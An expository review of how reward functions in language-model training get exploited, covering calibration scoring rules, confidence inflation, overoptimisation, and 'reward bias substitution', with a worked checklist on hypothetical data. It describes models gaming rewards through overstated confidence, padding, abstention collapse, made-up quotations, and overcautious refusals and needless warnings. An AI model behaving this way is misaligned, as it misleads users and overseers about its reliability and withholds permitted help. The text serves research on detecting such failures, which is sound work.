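Under the Brier score, overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the expected score as much as understating it by 20. Other proper scores treat the two errors differently. In one scheme that Tan and colleagues tested, a right answer scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% still gives the highest expected score. Reporting 90% lowers it by 0.130, while reporting 50% lowers it by only 0.047, so a model that cannot judge its chances exactly does better to err on the low side.

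They ordered a series of such schemes from most to least tolerant of overconfidence. Across three models and several datasets, the trained models' bias mostly followed that order. A developer of a medical assistant might therefore choose a cautious scheme, but the plain Brier score would be better for reducing excessive doubt.

The cautious scheme above also lowered accuracy, which the theory does not predict. The scheme meets all three conditions for resisting the exploit, and on most datasets the loss was small. On DeepMath, however, accuracy on easy problems was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for correctness alone and 51.1% for RLCR. A weak incentive on hard problems may be part of the reason. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, honestly reported, has an expected reward of 0.005 under this scheme, 0.010 under RLCR and 0.10 under a correctness reward.

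Lee and Lee proposed a method that also lowers stated confidence, apparently unintentionally. Their model states one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. Right answers lose points if the two differ, and wrong answers lose extra points for confident reasoning. On subjects outside the training data, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ECE to 0.16, from 0.20 with RLCR, and maths accuracy recovered to 56.5%. But the combined score is no longer proper. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, the best stated confidence for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is 58%. Smaller weights give a smaller shift. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this downward shift, which happens to offset overconfidence on unfamiliar questions but would make an already cautious model worse.

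### Reward models that favour high numbers

All these schemes need a way to tell whether an answer is right. Most preference training has only a reward model's score, and reward models that mark down hedged wording also mark down low stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to answers from RewardBench. The reward models they examined consistently scored an answer higher with a confidence of 7 to 10 than the same answer with 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. Models also stated higher confidence after training with PPO or DPO than before.

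Leng and colleagues offer two corrections. The first fine-tunes the reward model on such copies, so that it prefers high confidence on the answer that raters chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares the score with a running average:

reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

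If the average score is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 earns a reward of 1.9 at 90% confidence and 1.1 at 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

On school maths problems, the first correction reduced Llama-3-8B's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with PPO on an uncorrected reward model. General chat ability stayed about the same. However, neither correction is a proper scoring rule. The second reward is linear in confidence, so the model always maximises it by reporting 0% or 100%, depending on whether the answer is likely to score above average. The first teaches only whether high confidence should score above or below low confidence. Both methods remove the reward for blanket confidence, but neither gives the model a reason to report 70% when that is its actual confidence. On the same maths problems, the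 model trained with the second correction had an AUROC of only 0.56.

### From numbers to words

Users mostly read prose, but a reward for the stated confidence number doesn't depend on the prose. A model could write three sentences of caveats, add "Confidence: 95%", and lose none of that reward. If a factuality or safety reward raises the score for caveats, the model will keep writing them.

Training a model to state its confidence as a number seems to somewhat improve how it words its uncertainty. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to state percentages, using a Brier score averaged over all the percentages it might have written. They then asked the model to express its uncertainty while answering, and had GPT-4o estimate the confidence each reply implied. The figures are averages over five datasets.

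| Model and form of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, percentage | 0.277 | 0.59 |
| Untrained, prose | 0.191 | 0.62 |
| Trained, percentage | 0.108 | 0.67 |
| Trained, prose | 0.148 | 0.68 |

Before training, the model's prose was better calibrated than its percentages. Training on percentages reduced the calibration error in prose by about a quarter and the error in percentages by more than half. On HotpotQA, the training set, the error in prose fell from 0.28 to 0.16, but on StrategyQA, which requires several unstated steps of reasoning, it rose from 0.11 to 0.17. These results depend on GPT-4o interpreting phrases such as "fairly certain" as people would.

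A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence in a few fixed words. When Wang and colleagues trained with RLCR on the labels low, medium and high, the AUROC on maths was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for percentages. Three labels cannot express small differences in confidence. On other subjects, the labels had a lower calibration error than percentages (0.24 compared with 0.33), perhaps because a coarse scale leaves less room for extreme claims.

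Hedging in free text is harder to reward because the phrases have no fixed meanings. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers need an extra step to turn phrases into comparable numbers, and that the phrases may reflect a learned style more than real uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that models hedge rarely and use hedging words inconsistently. One workaround is to train the model's numerical confidence and adjust the wording afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a dictionary of the confidence range each hedging phrase conveys, then has a model rewrite the answer with phrases that match a target confidence. A group of language models supplied those ranges, so they may not match how human readers understand the phrases.

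The confidence a model expresses in words can also change separately from its underlying probabilities. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using words of certainty. The calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which is within the margin of error. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to four answer options, so the test could have missed a change in the wording the reward targeted.

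### Questions without an answer key

For a biography or advice, a developer can take the correctness signal from a reward model, as Leng and colleagues do, or from a judge that checks claims. The model's stated confidence is then a prediction of the grader's verdict. If a reward model gives an above-average score to a fluent but false answer, the policy learns to state that answer with high confidence.

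Tan and colleagues mention a method that attaches a confidence to every sentence of a long answer and gives each one a log score. Like a reward for factual precision, this encourages filler. If the stated confidence matches the probability that the sentence is true, a sentence with a 99% chance of being true loses 0.06 on average, while a useful detail with a 70% chance loses 0.61.

Some questions have no right answer because they leave out necessary information. The model could say so with 100% confidence, or guess and report near-zero confidence. Tan and colleagues leave open which is better. The developer has to decide, because the reward depends on whether the grader marks "not enough information" as right or wrong.

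Che and colleagues warn that a judge that is lenient towards hedged wording makes the Brier score less proper, in proportion to the leniency. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers that contain a hedge. A hedged answer with a 30% chance of being right then passes 37% of the time, so the stated confidence that maximizes reward rises to 37% and the RLCR reward rises from 0.09 to 0.14. The policy gets more reward by hedging in prose while overstating its confidence in numbers. A developer can prevent this by showing the judge the answer without the hedges or the stated confidence.

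## Checking whether a fix removed an exploit or moved it

A policy that stops padding its answers may start overstating its confidence, and one that stops refusing may add needless warnings instead. After any fix, a developer has to check whether another exploit has replaced the old one, both during training and after it ends.

### What to watch during training

The combined reward can rise while the model gets worse, as it did in the maths run with fixed equal weights and in the abstention collapse. Six other measurements detect most of these failures.

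| Measurement | Problem it can catch |
|---|---|
| Each reward separately | An easy reward rises while a harder one falls |
| Length of right and wrong answers | Padding, or reasoning that is disappearing |
| Refusals and warnings on harmless prompts | Needless caution |
| Coverage | A collapse into abstention |
| Average stated confidence beside accuracy | Overconfidence or inflated doubt |
| Quality by a measure outside the reward | Gains that exist only in the reward |

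Logging the separate rewards and the answer lengths at every step takes almost no compute. Most of the other measurements need a few hundred held-out prompts, which should stay the same throughout the run. It makes sense to run them often at the start, since Che and colleagues' model stopped answering questions within ten steps.

The outside measure is the most expensive and the easiest to get wrong. A judge given the same instructions as the reward tends to approve whatever the reward encouraged, as the judges given the rubric did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgments on held-out prompts, prompts written to provoke failures, safety tests and calibration checks.

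### Overoptimisation

An outside measure is necessary because a policy can be trained too long even on a fairly good reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the smaller ones with best-of-n and PPO. At first the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Then it levelled off and fell, while the smaller model's score could keep rising. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between the two scores as the measure of overoptimisation.

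A rare exploit is enough to produce this curve. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores them correctly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit that gets the top score although its quality is average.

| Answers sampled | Average quality of the best ordinary answer | Chance that an exploit wins | Average quality of the chosen answer |
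|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% | 1.19 |

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that under best-of-n and some related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If quality rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. A developer with trusted quality scores for a sample of answers can therefore search for the best n. The proof also covers the exact KL-penalised optimum as β varies, but a real training run may behave less regularly.

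How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The gain in the large model's score grew roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

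where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by only about ln 10, or 2.3. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the achievable gain by about 11%. The formula fitted the results closely, but the experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the starting model's answers, not PPO or GRPO.

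### KL penalties, ensembles, capped rewards and early stopping

The KL penalty is the most common of several general ways to limit overoptimisation, and evidence from small models supports it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with a method that rewards varied output and has no reference model. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, training with the KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while the other method overoptimised quickly at any rate above 10⁻⁷.

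However, a KL value that is safe for one model may be too high for another, so a developer can't copy a limit from someone else's run. Without the KL penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was badly overoptimised at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The penalty also does little to prevent common habits such as padding and caveats.

A reward ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses their average or their lowest score. Suppose one of three models adds 0.6 for an odd phrase and the other two add nothing. The average cuts the bonus to 0.2, and the lowest score removes it. If all three add 0.2 for length, neither method removes the bonus. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports earlier findings that ensembles work better when their members were pretrained separately, but that some exploits still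 raise every member's score. In one of those earlier studies, policies trained on ensembles still wrote longer summaries.

Capping the reward limits how much an answer can get for an extreme score. One way is to pass the answer's lead over a typical answer through 1/(1 + e^−lead). A good answer with a lead of 4 then receives 0.98, and a bizarre one with a lead of 8 receives barely more. But for an ordinary answer with a lead of 0, a 0.2 bonus for padding still adds 0.05, while a real improvement of 1 adds 0.23. Padding is still worth about a fifth as much as the improvement, as it was before the cap, so a cap works better against strange exploits than against common ones such as padding.

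Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on a measure not used in training. It works well when the damage comes late in training. It works less well for length, because a policy often learns to exploit length before it learns anything harder, so the best checkpoint may already produce padded answers.

These restraints limit how strongly training pushes the model, but the reward still favors the same traits. Correcting the reward for one trait changes which traits training favors, which can create a new problem.

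### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general instructions. Their reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which strongly penalised hedging in the earlier audit by Fein and colleagues. The full reward was

reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

The experiment used four training runs at each of three penalty strengths. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions with short free-form answers, and MMLU is multiple choice.

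| Measurement | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also got more factual questions wrong and expressed slightly more confidence. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer when a user objected, did not change significantly.

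Lamparth and colleagues attribute the damage to the penalty because the runs without it used the same data, reward model and number of steps. Those runs left TriviaQA accuracy, confidence and calibration almost unchanged, whereas the damage in the penalized runs grew with the penalty's strength. MMLU accuracy held steady, so the model had not lost ability in general. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would therefore have missed the damage and concluded that the fix worked.

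The researchers attribute the result to the model hedging less. Hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model already favours confident wording. I find the evidence that the penalty caused the damage stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points, so the model mostly became wrong more often without becoming less confident. The researchers did not test whether confidence had begun to earn more reward, or whether the penalised models refused more questions. The runs at λ = 8 also varied a lot, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29% to 52%.

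A length penalty can also leave other exploits in place. In a 2025 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty with PPO to three models. The policy's judged quality still declined late in training. The remaining exploit was over-cautious refusal, which they showed only through examples. Pressure for brevity could also favour sycophancy. In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, though this is only a correlation.

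### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues call this failure reward bias substitution. They classify a fix by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They look at how real quality changed and whether any unwanted trait other than the targeted one changed.

| Real quality | Other unwanted traits stayed the same | Another unwanted trait changed |
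|---|---|---|
| Improved | Success | Success with side effects |
| Unchanged | No effect | Substitution |
| Got worse | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Overcorrection here means any loss of quality without a shift to another trait, not only pushing a bias past zero. The right-hand column counts changes in either direction, so it would show side effects for a length fix that also reduced sycophancy. A developer should therefore check which way each trait moved before rejecting a fix.

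When a fix lowers quality, the developer can next try it at partial strength. If half the correction improves on the original policy, the full correction was too strong. If no partial strength helps, the trait probably carried useful information, and the developer needs a correction that separates the useful part from the bias.

Whether a fix works can also depend on the data used to estimate the bias. A length correction fitted to human choices may succeed where one fitted to a language model's choices fails, because length can correlate with different traits in the two sets of choices.

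### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score includes the true quality of every answer.

A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and accuracy, all measured in standard deviations, and a fix removes the length term. The rows of the table differ only in the starting model. The test answers, reward and fix are the same, so the test scores are too. If the traits are normally distributed and β = 1, removing the length term changes each of the other two traits by minus its correlation with length in the starting model's own answers.

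| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

When training stops rewarding length, the model loses whatever tended to come with length in its own answers. Its shorter answers will sound more confident if its long ones were hedged, and will be less accurate if its long ones were the accurate ones. A fixed set of answers from other sources doesn't show which traits came with length in the model's own answers.

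A developer can tell whether a fix removed an exploit or moved it by measuring the average quality and average traits of answers from the two trained policies, because those averages define the outcomes. This requires a sound measure of quality and a complete list of unwanted traits.

If the test answers come from the starting model, a developer can estimate what the optimal policy would do by weighting each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. But with β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight. A few answers then dominate the estimate, and it provides little information about answers the starting model rarely writes.

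Fixed tests are still useful for screening out poor reward models, but a model that passes also needs a trial run. In a 2025 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained policies on ten reward models of varying accuracy. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with PPO.

### Two length corrections tested again

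Lamparth and colleagues then retested two published corrections, the fitted curve from Huang and colleagues and the projection from Fein and colleagues. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter model and used five reward models to pick the best, with and without each correction.

On the open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, subtracting the curve cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

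For example, answers to one question might average 100 tokens and score about 1, while answers to another average 500 tokens and score about 3, with length making no difference to the score within either question. A line fitted to the pooled answers would rise by 0.005 per token. Subtracting it would lower an answer's score by 0.5 relative to an answer to the same question that is 100 tokens shorter. The correction would remove the pooled correlation but create a bias against longer answers within each question.

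The researchers used AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate to check whether the chosen answers improved. A judge chooses between two systems' answers, and a statistical model estimates how much the difference in length affected each choice, then predicts what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. For example, suppose two systems are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the extra length adds 0.5 to its log-odds of winning. That system's raw win rate is 62%, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

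The table shows the correlation within prompts and the adjusted win rate against the answers that the uncorrected reward model picked.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve | After projection | Win rate with curve | Win rate with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
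| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve significantly worsened the choices of two reward models and improved those of two others. On the GSM8K maths problems, it cut the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. The projection helped four of the five models on AlpacaEval but hurt the AllenAI model, even though it moved that model's within-prompt correlation closer to zero. So even the within-prompt correlation doesn't reliably predict whether a correction will help.

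The curve's win rates are all within two points of 50%, so the re-test is better evidence that the curve works inconsistently than that it does serious harm. Three of the five researchers had helped develop the projection, and the team used the curve at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model. Huang and colleagues had reported clear gains from training policies on curve-corrected scores.

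The adjusted win rate does not fully remove the effect of length. In a 2025 test by Yuan and colleagues, telling one model to write shorter or longer answers moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%. The adjustment also covers only length. If the judge tends to pick confident answers, a policy that replaces padding with false confidence may still appear to have improved.

### What 30 published fixes reported

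Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward bias, including many of the length corrections above. The reported results were not enough to show that any of the 30 methods worked without side effects.

- Five had at least one setting in which quality fell. For the curve and the projection, that evidence comes from the re-test.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other traits to rule out side effects or substitution.
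- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect of the fix on the quality of a policy.

None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, one of the traits a length correction seems most likely to change. The review doesn't show that most of these fixes failed. ODIN and the method from Zhao and colleagues are among the twelve with better policies and may well be successes.

Park and colleagues described the effect of their length term on summary quality as not statistically significant. In their review, Lamparth and colleagues also dispute this reading. They estimate that the win rate in one setting fell from about 56% to 45%, which they consider significant, although the estimate comes from a single training run for each penalty strength.

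### A checklist, worked on a penalty for refusals

The following steps adapt Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations for a developer with a single fix to test:

1. Before training, list the traits that might change, including length, warnings, refusals, stated confidence and sycophancy. Choose a measure of quality that does not share the reward's instructions.
2. Record the spread of reward scores before and after the fix. Halving every score leaves rankings unchanged but has the same effect as doubling β. GRPO largely removes this effect.
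3. Train one policy with the fix and one without it, from the same starting model and with the same settings. Repeat both with several random seeds. Best-of-n is a cheaper first check.
4. Sample answers from both policies on the same held-out prompts. Measure quality and every trait on the list.
5. Compare each change with its margin of error, then classify the outcome.
6. If quality fell, try the fix at partial strength.
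7. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family.

Suppose a developer adds a penalty for refusing harmless prompts. The invented results below come from 1,000 prompts for each measurement.

| Measurement | Without penalty | With penalty | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 14% | 5% | ±2.5 points |
| Harmful prompts answered unsafely | 2.0% | 2.3% | ±1.3 points |
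| Factual questions answered correctly | 74% | 74% | ±3.8 points |
| Average stated confidence | 78% | 77% | ±1.5 points |
| Warnings per answer | 0.4 | 1.3 | ±0.1 |
| Average length in tokens | 180 | 240 | ±12 |

The penalty cut refusals by nine points with no clear change in safety or accuracy, but the new policy gives about three times as many warnings, and its answers are a third longer. In blind comparisons, people prefer the new policy's answers only 46% of the time, plus or minus three points. Because quality fell while warnings and length rose, this is substitution, with heavily qualified answers replacing refusals. A report with only the first three rows would have missed this.

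The developer then tests the safety grader on matched pairs and finds that adding a warning to a harmless answer raises its score. The developer corrects the grader and trains again, keeping the refusal penalty. The model now refuses 6% of harmless prompts, gives 0.4 warnings per answer and averages 184 tokens. Unsafe answers, accuracy and confidence stay within their margins of the first policy. People prefer the new answers to the first policy's in 56% of comparisons. By these measurements, the combined fix is a success.

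These margins cover only the choice of prompts. Differences between training runs can be much larger, as the wide interval for TriviaQA accuracy showed, so one run with each reward isn't enough. Testing many traits also produces false alarms. If ten traits are unchanged and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution. A developer can rerun the comparison on new prompts for any trait that seems to have changed.

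### Traits outside the measured set

The GRPO experiment used one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one training dataset, and tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy as unwanted traits. Larger models may learn different substitute exploits, or may shorten their answers without losing accuracy. Averages can also hide a change, since a policy that pads its answers to simple questions and shortens its answers to hard ones can have the same average length as before.

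Even a careful check can show at most that no exploit on the list replaced the old one. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit of the same Skywork reward model. It found ten attributes that the reward model favoured and a frontier language model disfavoured, including invented supporting details, a made-up quotation attributed to a named official, and triple spaces between words. Few developers would think to check for triple spaces, so it is also worth reading a random sample of the trained policy's answers.
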